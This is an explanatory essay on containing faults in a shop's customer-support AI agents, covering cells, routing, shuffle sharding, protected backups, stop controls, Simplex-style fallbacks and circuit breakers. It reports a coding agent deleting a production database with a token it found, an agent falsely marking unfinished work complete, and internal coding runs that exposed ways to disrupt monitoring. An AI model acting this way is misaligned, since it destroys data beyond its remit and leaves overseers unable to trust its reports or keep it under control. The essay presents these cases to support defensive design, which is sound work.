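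Suppose that under the separate plan the form lacks something important in 4% of cases, or 20 a day, and the refund agent passes those to staff. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, handling them costs about $50 a day. The separate plan therefore looks better, and it also keeps the payment password away from agents that read strangers' messages.

The same reasoning may not apply to the email agent. The shop can't unsend an email, which is a reason to separate this agent from the research agent too. But a sensible reply depends on the whole conversation, and a form would leave out most of it. The shop could reasonably keep these two agents together and accept that a wrong note will sometimes produce a wrong email. It would also have to decide whether to run several copies of each domain, each serving some of the customers.

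The choice for the refund agent could change if the form leaves out more than expected. Omissions that nobody notices, such as the replacement coat, are dangerous because the refund agent pays instead of asking staff. At the low end of the estimate, the separate plan saves $200 a day, so it would lose its advantage if such omissions caused more than about three wrong refunds a day. Staff can check for them by comparing a sample of refunds with the original conversations, and the shop can add a field for any omission that recurs.

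## How many domains, and how large

Giving the refund agent its own domain limits what a wrong note can do, but the shop still has one refund agent and one shared memory for all 10,000 conversations a day. A fault in either could affect any customer. The shop can also run several copies of the agents and their memory, each serving a different group of customers.

### Cells

AWS builds many of its own services this way and calls each copy a cell. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) traces the idea to a ship's bulkheads, which divide the hull into watertight compartments so that a hole floods only one. Each cell has everything it needs to run and shares no data with other cells. If a service has ten equal cells and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected.

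A router sends each request to a cell based on a piece of information in the request, called the partition key. A separate set of administrative programs, the control plane, creates cells and moves customers between them. AWS advises choosing a key that follows the natural divisions of the work, so that few requests need more than one cell. The shop should use the customer's account number, which keeps all of a customer's conversations in one cell. If a customer quotes an error back to the shop, the error then returns only to the cell it came from.

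Each cell has a fixed maximum size, and the service grows by adding cells. This makes testing more practical, because engineers can load one cell until it fails but can rarely simulate the load of the whole service. A cell with a tenth of the shop's customers would handle about 42 conversations an hour. The shop might test it at 150 and add another cell before any cell regularly exceeds 100.

Adding a cell can move many customers to a different one. A simple router might scramble the account number, divide it by the number of cells and use the remainder to pick a cell. Going from ten cells to eleven would then move about 91% of customers. AWS describes a router that instead sorts customers into a large, fixed number of buckets and looks up each bucket's cell in a table. With 1,000 buckets, an eleventh cell would take over about 91 of them, so only about 9% of customers would move. A second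 table can override the first for particular customers, so the shop could isolate someone whose messages keep crashing an agent.

### The router

Every request passes through the router, so a fault there can reach every cell. AWS calls the router a single point of failure and recommends making it as thin as possible, so that it only finds the right cell and forwards the request. The router should also keep its table in memory so it can keep working when the control plane is down.

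A fault in a shared entry point can affect every application behind it. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes such an outage on 29 October 2025 in the Microsoft service of that name, which carries internet traffic to the applications of Microsoft and its customers. Changes made under two versions of the control plane had produced a faulty configuration. Microsoft released it in stages and checked the health of each stage, but every check passed because the crash came later, in a clean-up step. By then the faulty configuration had spread worldwide and become part of the saved copy marked "last known good". The outage affected every application on the platform, and reloading the configurations took about four and a half hours.

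Like Cloudflare, Microsoft has since made its servers keep running on the last good configuration. Tiwari and colleagues also announced a plan to divide Front Door into small cells by June 2026.

A router can also keep running but send requests to the wrong place, as Anthropic's did in August 2025. In the shop, misrouting would carry one cell's errors into another. Each cell can guard against this by checking the account number itself and refusing customers who belong to another cell.

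The shop's orchestrator would make a poor router, because it reads customers' messages and can pass a false instruction to every agent. Each cell should have its own orchestrator, and the router should be a few lines of ordinary code that do not read those messages.

When a cell fails, the shop should hand its customers to staff until it knows the cause, rather than have the router send them to the other nine cells. AWS points out that cells exist to limit failures, not to back each other up. If a customer's message crashed the first cell, moving that customer would crash the next one too.

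### What division buys

Suppose a service has two faults a year, and each causes a loss of 100 units while the service is undivided, so the expected loss is 200 units a year. The owner then splits the service into ten equal domains, and a tenth of all faults affect every domain at once through a common cause (β = 0.1 in the beta-factor model).

If there are still two faults a year in total, the common causes cost 2 × 0.1 × 100 = 20. The other faults each affect one domain and cost 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18. The expected loss falls from 200 to 38. With n domains, it is

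200 × (β + (1 − β)/n)

No number of domains can bring this below 20.

If each new domain instead has its own faults at the old rate of two a year, there are 18 ordinary faults a year, each causing a loss of 10, and the common causes still add 20. The expected loss is 200, the same as before, and only the largest ordinary loss is smaller.

| Domains | Largest ordinary loss | Expected yearly loss, same total number of faults | Expected yearly loss, each domain has faults at the old rate |
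|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 110 | 200 |
| 5 | 20 | 56 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 38 | 200 |
| 20 | 5 | 29 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 22 | 200 |

Dividing the system into cells therefore helps most with faults that come from the work itself. The shop's 10,000 conversations will produce about five wrong notes a day whether it has one cell or ten, but with ten, each note will reach fewer customers. Division helps less with faults that come from the cells themselves. Each new cell adds a server that can break and a password that can expire, so division only replaces a few large losses with many small ones.

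Small losses may still be much easier to handle. If staff need five minutes per conversation, four people can take over a cell with 42 conversations an hour. Taking over the whole service would require 35 people, which is probably more than the shop has available.

AWS argues that cells also fail less often and recover faster, because their limited size makes them easier to test and repair. If so, the expected loss would fall even for faults that come from the copies. This is plausible, but AWS gives no measurements, and running ten copies also creates more chances to misconfigure one.

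### Errors that spread between agents

Dividing the shop into cells also helps when errors can multiply, because each note has fewer readers. In the undivided shop, if agents accept nine notes in ten, a wrong note left in place for a whole day leads to nine more on average (R = 9). With ten cells, it has a tenth as many readers, and R falls to 0.9. The shop's hourly check would already keep R below 0.4 without cells, so this benefit matters mainly on days when the check fails.

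Boundaries also limit an error that does take off. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, model a large population of randomly connected agents. If R is above 1, an error that takes off reaches a share S of the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

For R = 2, S is about 80%. Splitting the agents into 16 isolated groups caps the damage at 5% of the population, even though R within each group stays the same.

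This cap assumes that the error starts in only one group and that agents can't pass messages between groups. If messages between groups can sustain an outbreak by themselves, the error can reach a large share of all agents, however many groups there are. The shop could easily create a route for such messages by accident, for example by letting every cell's research agent write to the same staff handbook.

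#### When agents follow one another under stress

Nagaraj and Lee also describe a kind of loss that shrinks more slowly. In this model, the agents share no model, prompt or tool. The harm each agent does is a random amount of its own plus λ (lambda) times the average harm done by the other agents. Agents pay more attention to one another under stress, which occurs 3% of the time, so λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

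If each agent's own harm averages 0.15, the population average is 0.15/(1 − λ), which is 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 under stress. Adding agents doesn't average out this difference, because they all become more deferential at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee measure the excess loss as the average harm in the worst 5% of cases minus the overall average. It was 0.121 in a simulation with one group of agents.

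They then split the agents into m groups that respond only to their own members. They prove that the excess never rises as m increases and that it approaches zero. In the simulation, the excess fell roughly in proportion to m^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of groups from 16 to 64 cut it by about half, from 0.023 to 0.011.

Even this slow improvement requires each group to experience stress independently. A holiday rush would hit all the shop's cells on the same day, and if they all became more deferential at once, the division into cells would not reduce this excess. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether agents become more deferential under stress. They cite an experiment in which language models trusted their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human finance professionals. That suggests λ is fairly low in normal conditions, but it is weak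 evidence about what happens in a crisis.

### Shuffle sharding

Cells give every customer in a group the same servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes an alternative in which the groups overlap. Suppose a service has eight servers and each customer uses two. With four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash servers takes down one pair and a quarter of the service. Shuffle sharding instead gives each customer a random pair from all the possible ones, of which there are 8 × 7/2 = 28. (An older post, AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 because it counts each pair twice.)

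When one customer's requests crash both of its servers, the effect on another customer depends on how much their pairs overlap:

| Servers in common | Chance | Effect on the other customer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 in 28 | Loses service |
| One | 12 in 28 | Can use its other server |
| None | 15 in 28 | Notices nothing |

The average share of other customers who lose service falls from about a quarter to a twenty-eighth, with no extra servers. But this works only if requests that fail on one server are retried on the other. The odds improve quickly in larger systems. AWS's internet address service, Route 53, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain name. This gives so many combinations that no two domain names need to share more than two servers.

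However, the method can make wrong answers worse. A fluent false answer doesn't trigger a retry as a crash does. If both of one customer's servers had the 90-day note in memory, 13 in 28 other customers would use at least one of those servers and might receive the false rule, compared with about a quarter under fixed pairs. A customer who quoted the rule could also carry it to a third server. The shop should therefore avoid overlapping memories, although servers could overlap for work that saves no data. AWS likewise allows shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells, because cells must not share data.

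*Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes Physalia, a database that helps manage Amazon's cloud storage. Each storage volume has its own tiny cell, with copies on seven servers, and the control plane tries to give each server a different mix of cells. If a harmful update crashes all seven of a cell's servers, only that cell should be lost, because the others keep enough copies elsewhere.

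The shop could use equally small domains for notes about a single customer, such as a preference for phone calls, since other customers' conversations don't need them. Notes about policies are useful only if many conversations share them, so an error in one can affect all of those conversations.

### Dividing the work

The shop could also create more domains by splitting the work into smaller steps, each with its own agent. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how much information this loses. In the model, agents at the bottom of a team gather N findings, and each level above summarises what it receives. An agent that receives b findings passes each one on with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone and δ (delta) measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. A team with k levels then delivers

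C^k × N^(1−δ)

findings. The second factor is the same for every k. Smaller workloads at each level don't help, because the findings have to pass through more levels, and each level multiplies the result by C again.

To measure these numbers, He used records of 600 research tasks in which an agent searched the web. In the 550 cases where a search returned only one result, the agent used or mentioned it in its next step 57.1% of the time, after a correction for chance matches. Crowding lowered the chance that the agent would ever use a source (δ ≈ 0.34). In another 1,012 records, from teams of agents, about one in 16 handoffs appeared to lead to work that missed the request. With the two losses combined, a team with two levels keeps about 53.6% of what a single agent would, and a team with three keeps 28.7%.

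Extra levels also reduce the number of errors that can enter the one context that lasts for the whole task. With 10,000 findings and two levels, the top agent reads 100 summaries instead of all 10,000 findings. After weighing this benefit against the lost findings, He estimates that two or three levels are best for tasks of the sizes measured. Two levels can also be cheaper for large tasks, since a single agent's cost grows faster than its workload. Above 403 findings, two levels deliver more than a single agent at the same cost.

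These estimates are rough. The 57.1% figure is for an agent using its own search results, not another agent's report, and it counts a useless result as a loss. That probably exaggerates the drawback of extra levels. But He treats a single error in the top agent's context as total failure, which exaggerates the benefit of extra levels.

A shop conversation might involve ten facts, far below 403, so the shop has no reason to add levels to save money. Dividing by customer adds no handoffs where findings could be lost, because each conversation stays in one cell.

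### How many cells for the shop

The shop has to choose a number of cells that keeps failures manageable without making each cell too small to monitor. The table assumes staff still read 300 conversations in total, spread evenly across the cells.

| Cells | Conversations per hour in each | Staff needed to take over one | R for a note left all day, if agents accept 90% | Conversations sampled in each | Error rate possible in a cell with a clean sample |
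|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 35 | 9 | 300 | Up to 1% |
| 4 | 104 | 9 | 2.25 | 75 | Up to 4% |
| 10 | 42 | 4 | 0.9 | 30 | Up to 10% |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | Up to 63% |

Ten cells is a reasonable choice because it is about the smallest number that keeps R below 1 for a full day under the pessimistic assumption, and four staff members can take over a failed cell. With 100 cells, the shop would know almost nothing about the error rate in any one. It would also waste more work, because a correct note in one cell doesn't help the others, so up to 100 research agents might have to look up the same rule.

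Each cell would contain two failure domains, as in the separate plan. The first would hold the refund agent, and the second would hold the remaining two agents with their orchestrator and memory. The shop can also release a new prompt to one cell before the others.

The cells would still share the router, the hosted model, the order database, the payment service and the written policy, so β is probably well above 0.1. If it were 0.5, the expected loss in the earlier example would be 110 with ten cells and 105 with twenty. The shop would then gain far more from reducing what the cells share than from adding cells.

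Ten cells shouldn't add much to model fees, because the supplier charges by usage. The larger burden is monitoring ten copies and keeping them up to date. AWS recommends cells mainly for services where any downtime does great damage, and ten copies may be too many for a shop with one or two engineers. It could start by dividing only the shared memory into ten parts. This would reduce R by the same amount, but a crash of the common server would still stop every agent.

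## Deciding what must stay protected

Ten cells limit how many customers one fault can reach, but staff still have to repair the cell that failed. They can't do that if the same fault has wiped the backups or locked them out of the controls. The parts they need for the repair make up the protected core. A part belongs in the core if the shop's losing it in the same fault would prevent people from seeing what happened, stopping the fault or restoring service.

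The order database can stay outside the protected set because staff could restore it from a backup, but the backup has to be inside. The hosted model can also stay outside, since staff can stop the agents and answer customers without it.

### The nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

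The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system. When a login there failed to match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

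The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane, the founder, wrote this account in anger at both suppliers. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the command, the token's reach and the lack of any way to undo the deletion. But Crane says Railway didn't offer narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab says it did but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

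Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane and Railway both said the data was back, although Jarmak says the backups could not be recovered. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used, but the agent's command hadn't destroyed it.

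### Recovery outside the domain it recovers

Jarmak concludes that the means of recovery must lie outside the failure domain they recover. At PocketOS, one token gave access to both the database and its backups, though a diagram might have shown them as separate. Under this rule, an agent must not have any password that would let it delete, overwrite or replace a backup, or shorten the time the system keeps it. An agent that cuts that time from 30 days to one removes 29 days of backups without deleting any of them by name. Agents can still check when the last backup ran on a read-only page.

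Keeping copies in different places doesn't protect them if one provider can delete or block them all. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, and copying the data between regions didn't prevent the loss. The fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A customer with every copy at Railway may have been unable to reach any of them that day, however carefully Railway had separated them.

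Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, and its remedy was to apply the same wait to deletion commands sent by software. This works if someone notices the data is missing within two days. It helps much less against an agent that slowly overwrites good records with wrong ones, because there is no deletion request to delay.

The scheduler can also reach the shop's backups, so the shop should move them to an account that the administrator's password doesn't open, preferably at another company. It should also keep several nights' copies, since even a backup that nobody can delete may contain the 90-day note.

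### Engineers locked out of their own repair

OpenAI lost the means to repair its systems during an outage on 11 December 2024, which it described in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). The company ran its services on hundreds of clusters of machines. Kubernetes, a program that starts and connects other programs, managed each cluster through a control plane.

That afternoon OpenAI installed a new monitoring service, which made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines did this at once and overwhelmed the control plane. The models could mostly run without it, but services needed it to look up one another's addresses. Services could still use saved addresses for about 20 minutes, which hid the problem while the installation continued.

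Alarms went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16. They only had to remove the monitoring service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to access. They shrank clusters, blocked new requests and added capacity, all at the same time, until they regained enough control. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they had identified the cause, and the last at 7:38.

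OpenAI promised "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the control plane that works in any circumstances, much like the one Cloudflare built after its own outages. It also said it would make its models less dependent on the control plane, so they could keep serving customers longer during a repair.

### Applying the test to the shop

The shop could lose each part of its core in a fault that started with an agent:

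| Part | What people can't do without it | How the same fault could take it | What would keep it outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | Restore orders and shared memory | The scheduler's password opens the backup storage | A separate account that no agent or scheduler can open |
| Stop control | Halt refunds and emails | A looping agent overloads the server that runs the stop button | A switch at the payment and email services |
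| Power to grant permissions | Take access from an agent and give it to staff | An agent finds the administrator's password and widens its own access | An account with its own login, for two named people |
| Log | See what happened | An agent edits the log, or the log's server crashes | A separate store that accepts new entries but no changes |
| Minimum service without AI | Serve customers during the repair | The returns page calls the hosted model | A plain web form, a read-only copy of the orders, and staff |

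A stop button that works through the harness fails if the harness has crashed or an agent is ignoring the harness. Staff can still stop refunds in those cases by cancelling the refund agent's password at the payment service. An automatic stop also needs a signal that agents can't weaken. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 on two internal coding runs that exposed ways to disrupt its monitoring, and neither run stopped automatically.

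The power to grant permissions is easy to overlook because it has no visible effect on a normal day. If an agent has this power, it can give itself a new password after being stopped and resume. Staff who lose the power can't stop the refunds, even if they see them going out.

The log should record what the payment service did, and never rely on an agent's own account. Jarmak describes a coding agent that took over a task from an earlier attempt. It inherited a list showing most steps as complete, marked the rest complete and reported that it had finished, although neither attempt had changed any code. The same caution applies to the "confession" in Crane's title, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model can write a fluent explanation afterwards even if it doesn't describe what led to the deletion, so the command in Railway's records is better evidence.

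### Why the core has to stay small

The protected core should be small, because each part needs the strictest testing, staff have to practise using it, and it can still fail when they need it. Suppose recovery requires every part to work, and each has an independent 1% chance of being broken that day. Recovery then succeeds 95% of the time with five parts and 82% of the time with 20.

New components can also damage existing ones. OpenAI installed its monitoring service so that engineers could see more of what was happening, but the service caused them to lose control of the clusters.

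*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* explains that Canadian rules require a nuclear power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from the systems that run it. The safety systems must also be isolated from each other as far as possible. A safety system that only has to shut down the reactor can be far simpler than one that also has to produce electricity efficiently.

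For the shop, this means leaving some useful things outside the protected part of the system. An AI assistant that summarises the log would help staff in an emergency, but it can work from a copy. If the assistant fails, staff can still read the log themselves.

### The Simplex architecture

Backups and stop controls help after something has gone wrong, which is too late for an aircraft about to hit the ground. In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to act earlier, known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

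*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but stop it from adding, removing or altering any item. When it finishes, they quickly check whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

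A flight computer can't use quite the same check, because it may have no way to tell whether a steering command is the best one. It can, however, work out whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. Simplex therefore uses a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. At each check:

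1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out where the system could be by the next check if it allows that action.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the module allows the action.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The timing depends on the difference between admissible and recoverable states, as defined in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can guarantee that the system stays recoverable. An aircraft diving towards a mountain breaks no limit until it gets too close, but it stops being recoverable before that. The module has to switch while the aircraft is still recoverable.

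The simple controller may perform only one predefined manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose simple controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The Boeing 777 has a more elaborate fallback for its new, complex normal controller. The secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's rules, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

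Sha says engineers must prove that faults in the capable controller can't corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between them, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault in the fault hypothesis. The first requirement makes the simple controller a fault containment region, so it would give no guarantee if the capable controller could reconfigure it.

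### A car at 20 metres per second

Consider a self-driving car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller does nothing but brake, at 5 m/s². The distance it needs is

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

The decision module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 m between checks, so the module must switch at 42 m. If it measured 41 m and left the capable controller in control for one more interval, the next reading would be 39 m, and braking would no longer stop the car in time.

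The 2 m margin assumes that the car doesn't speed up between checks. If the capable controller could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² in that time, the car would travel slightly further and then need more distance to stop, so the module would have to switch at about 43.2 m. The switching distance must allow for the worst action the capable controller could take, even if that controller has never done anything like it.

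The guarantee also depends on the brakes and the road. On a wet surface that halves the deceleration, the car needs 80 m to stop, so a module set to 42 m would let it crash. This could happen without any software fault if someone left rain out of the fault hypothesis.

### How much of this carries over to agents

Simplex needs a clear limit, a way to predict what could happen before the next check, and a fallback that works. According to slides on Sha's 2001 paper, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, designers can build this kind of recovery systematically when linear equations describe the system piece by piece. No such equations describe a customer's complaint, so designers can't use this method for a system that handles complaints.

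The shop's payments are most like the car, because the money paid out before staff can stop a faulty agent is similar to a stopping distance. Suppose the payment service accepts at most one refund a minute across all ten cells, and none above $200. If staff need ten minutes to notice a misbehaving agent and stop it, the shop can pay out up to $2,000 in that time. The shop wanted to lose no more than $1,000 in a day, so it must either stop the agent within five minutes or lower the maximum refund to $100. This calculation holds however the model behaves, but it limits only the total and can't be used to check whether a particular $60 refund is right.

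A verified fallback is much harder to find. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to teams of agents in engineering, where the fallback can be a validated solver or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart, but there is no validated program for calming an upset customer. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language models an open question, because agents fail by reasoning badly and ignoring procedures, while older systems fail through broken hardware or explicit logic errors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that conventional safety shields enforce formal limits, whereas a check on the meaning of an agent's proposed change can only be right with some probability.

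Even a good guard needs correct information. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never worked out where she was going. A braking rule can't stop the car for an obstacle that the software hasn't recognised. The shop's 30-day check would have the same weakness if it took the order date from another agent instead of the order database.

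In Simplex, the safety argument rests on the guard, so a company should be able to replace the model without redoing that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying guards removes this benefit. The shop would lose it by setting its limits based on how its current model behaves, because the next version may behave differently.

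Where no reliable guard exists, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task so that one is possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need AI to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, the shop could have the email agent choose from approved messages and fill in a date and an amount. Customers would get stiffer emails, but an ordinary program could check them.

### When stopping does harm

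A train that halts after a fault is usually safe, but many systems have no equivalent safe state. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, which can put people at risk even if the car hits no one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that emergency braking deals mainly with forward collisions, only one of many kinds of accident. If the braking system is too quick to brake, the main controller has to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger it.

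Stopping the shop's agents leaves some customers with a cancelled order and no refund, and others with no reply. The fallback doesn't have to do everything the agents do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that Simplex never requires its two controllers to do the same job. The shop has three plausible fallbacks, each covering only part of the work.

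In read-only mode, the agents can look things up but can't pay, write to memory or change orders. This keeps much of the service running and stops most of the damage. But an agent can still leak an address it reads, as Jarmak warns, or repeat the 90-day promise in a reply. If a fault involves private data, the shop has to cut off reading as well.

Handover to people covers a much wider range of problems, as long as enough people are available. Four people can take over one failed cell, but if all the agents stop, the backlog grows by about 369 conversations an hour and reaches nearly 1,500 after four hours.

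People may also come in too late. Some engineers want AI agents to respond first to technical faults and call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents will one day try to repair a fault they don't understand and make it worse. People would then have to deal with the original problem, the failed repairs and perhaps agents that are still trying. Hochstein has no incident counts to support this prediction, but it gives the shop a good reason to call staff after a fixed time, whatever the agents report, and to remove the agents' ability to make changes before staff begin.

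A fixed procedure is the closest thing to Sha's simple controller. An ordinary program could pay a refund if the order is under 30 days old, the warehouse has scanned the returned item, the amount matches the price paid, and nobody has refunded it already. All other refunds would wait for staff. The program is short enough to test thoroughly, but it handles only cases that someone foresaw, and it repeats any mistake in the written policy. It may also stop working without anyone noticing, for example when someone renames a field in the order database. The shop could send five of its 500 daily refunds through the program all year round, so a breakage shows up before an emergency.

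### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act mentions fallbacks of this kind but doesn't require them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Article 14 is more specific about the stop control, and calls for a stop button or similar way to interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

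The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates. Customer support for a shop isn't on the list, and Article 15 probably doesn't apply to it. Article 15 would cover a bank that used similar agents to judge whether people can repay a loan.

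## Stopping a fault at a boundary or after it has crossed

Stopping all the agents would soon leave staff with a long backlog, so the shop also needs ways to contain a fault without stopping them all. It can try to block the fault at the boundary between two domains. If the fault has already crossed, the shop can find the work the fault has reached and stop only that.

### What boundary checks let through

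| Mechanism | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check that silences a faulty part | Crashes, garbled output, results that change from run to run | A mistake that the part makes every time |
| Time-out | Endless waiting for a part that has stopped | A wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated calls to a service that keeps returning errors | Wrong answers that carry no error code |
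| Separate queue and budget | One part using up capacity that others need | Any harm that fits within the budget |
| Fixed message format | Missing fields, impossible values, stray sentences | A false value of the right type |
| Content check | Claims that contradict a reliable reference | Claims that no reference covers, and mistakes that the checker shares |

The 90-day note would get past a self-check, a time-out, a circuit breaker and a budget. The refund form keeps the note from the refund agent only because the form has no field for return periods, and a content check catches it only because the shop has a written policy to compare it with. None of these mechanisms reliably stops a plausible wrong answer.

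### Parts that check themselves

In *A Framework for Node-Level Fault Tolerance in Distributed Real-time Systems*, Aidemark, Folkesson and Karlsson call a computer fail-silent if it sends only correct output, no output, or output that the receiver can recognise as wrong. A system of fail-silent computers needs fewer spare copies, but each computer needs good internal error detection. Kopetz asks how often computers are fail-silent in practice, since a design with a single spare has no defence against a part that keeps sending wrong output the receiver can't recognise.

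Aidemark and colleagues propose running every critical task twice and comparing the results. If they differ, the computer runs the task a third time and takes the majority answer. If no two results match, it sends nothing. In their calculations for a car's electronic brakes, reliability after one year was 55% higher than with computers that shut down at every fault.

The method works because most hardware faults are brief and rarely spoil two runs. A language model's mistakes can be much more persistent. Suppose the research agent misreads a promotion with probability p, always in the same way. The majority answer is then wrong with probability

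p² × (3 − 2p)

If p is 1%, voting cuts the error rate to about 0.03%. If the promotion is so badly worded that p is 80%, voting raises it to about 90%. Repeated runs remove random slips but make a systematic misreading look better supported.

A part's check on itself can also fail along with the part. Kopetz and Bauer, in *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, report that experiments that deliberately introduced faults showed the need for a guardian, an independent unit that stores the times when its computer should send messages. Without one, a faulty computer, called a "babbling idiot", could fill a shared channel with messages at the wrong times. The shop's equivalent is a request limit in the harness, where the agent can't change it.

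### Time-outs, retries and queues

A time-out is the longest a caller will wait for a reply. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends first deciding what share of good replies the caller is willing to abandon, such as one in 1,000, and then setting the time-out to the period within which 99.9% of replies normally arrive. A time-out that is too short can turn a slight slowdown into an outage, because callers give up on requests that would have succeeded and send them again.

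Retries multiply when several layers each retry. With three tries at each of five layers, one customer's request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests to a database that is already struggling. Agents add a layer of retries that nobody configured, since a model may try again after reading an error message. Amazon prefers to retry at a single layer and to cap the rate. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example cap of 60 retries a minute per process, after which the process stops retrying failed requests.

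The payment service may have sent the refund even if the request timed out, because its reply could have been lost afterwards. The harness should attach the same reference number to every attempt at that refund, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat and pay only once.

Separate queues and budgets apply the bulkhead idea inside a cell, keeping one part from using up what others need. But long queues cause delays. In Google's example, the queue holds ten times as many requests as the server can process at once, and each takes 0.1 seconds to process, so a request that joins a full queue finishes after 1.1 seconds. If an agent needs 20 seconds per request, customers at the back of the same queue wait nearly four minutes, and many will have left or asked again by then. The shop should keep its queues short and pass the overflow to staff early.

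### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker sits between a caller and a service and blocks calls that would probably fail. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

- Closed: calls go through while the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many in a set period, it opens.
- Open: every call fails at once, without reaching the service, until a timer runs out.
- Half-open: a few trial calls go through. If they succeed, the breaker closes, and if any fails, it opens again.

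The half-open state matters because a recovering service can handle only a small share of its normal load. Google gives the example of a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began to collapse at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 would probably not stop the collapse. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

Amazon is less keen on circuit breakers, saying they give a system a second way of behaving that is difficult to test and can considerably lengthen recovery. It prefers to limit retries. Microsoft warns that when one breaker covers several services, failures in one service can block calls to the healthy ones.

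For AI, the bigger weakness is that a breaker can miss wrong answers because of what it counts. By default, the breaker in Microsoft's .NET programming tools counts exceptions, which are calls that end in an error. A hosted model that confuses days and months returns no errors, so the breaker would stay closed all day and keep letting calls through.

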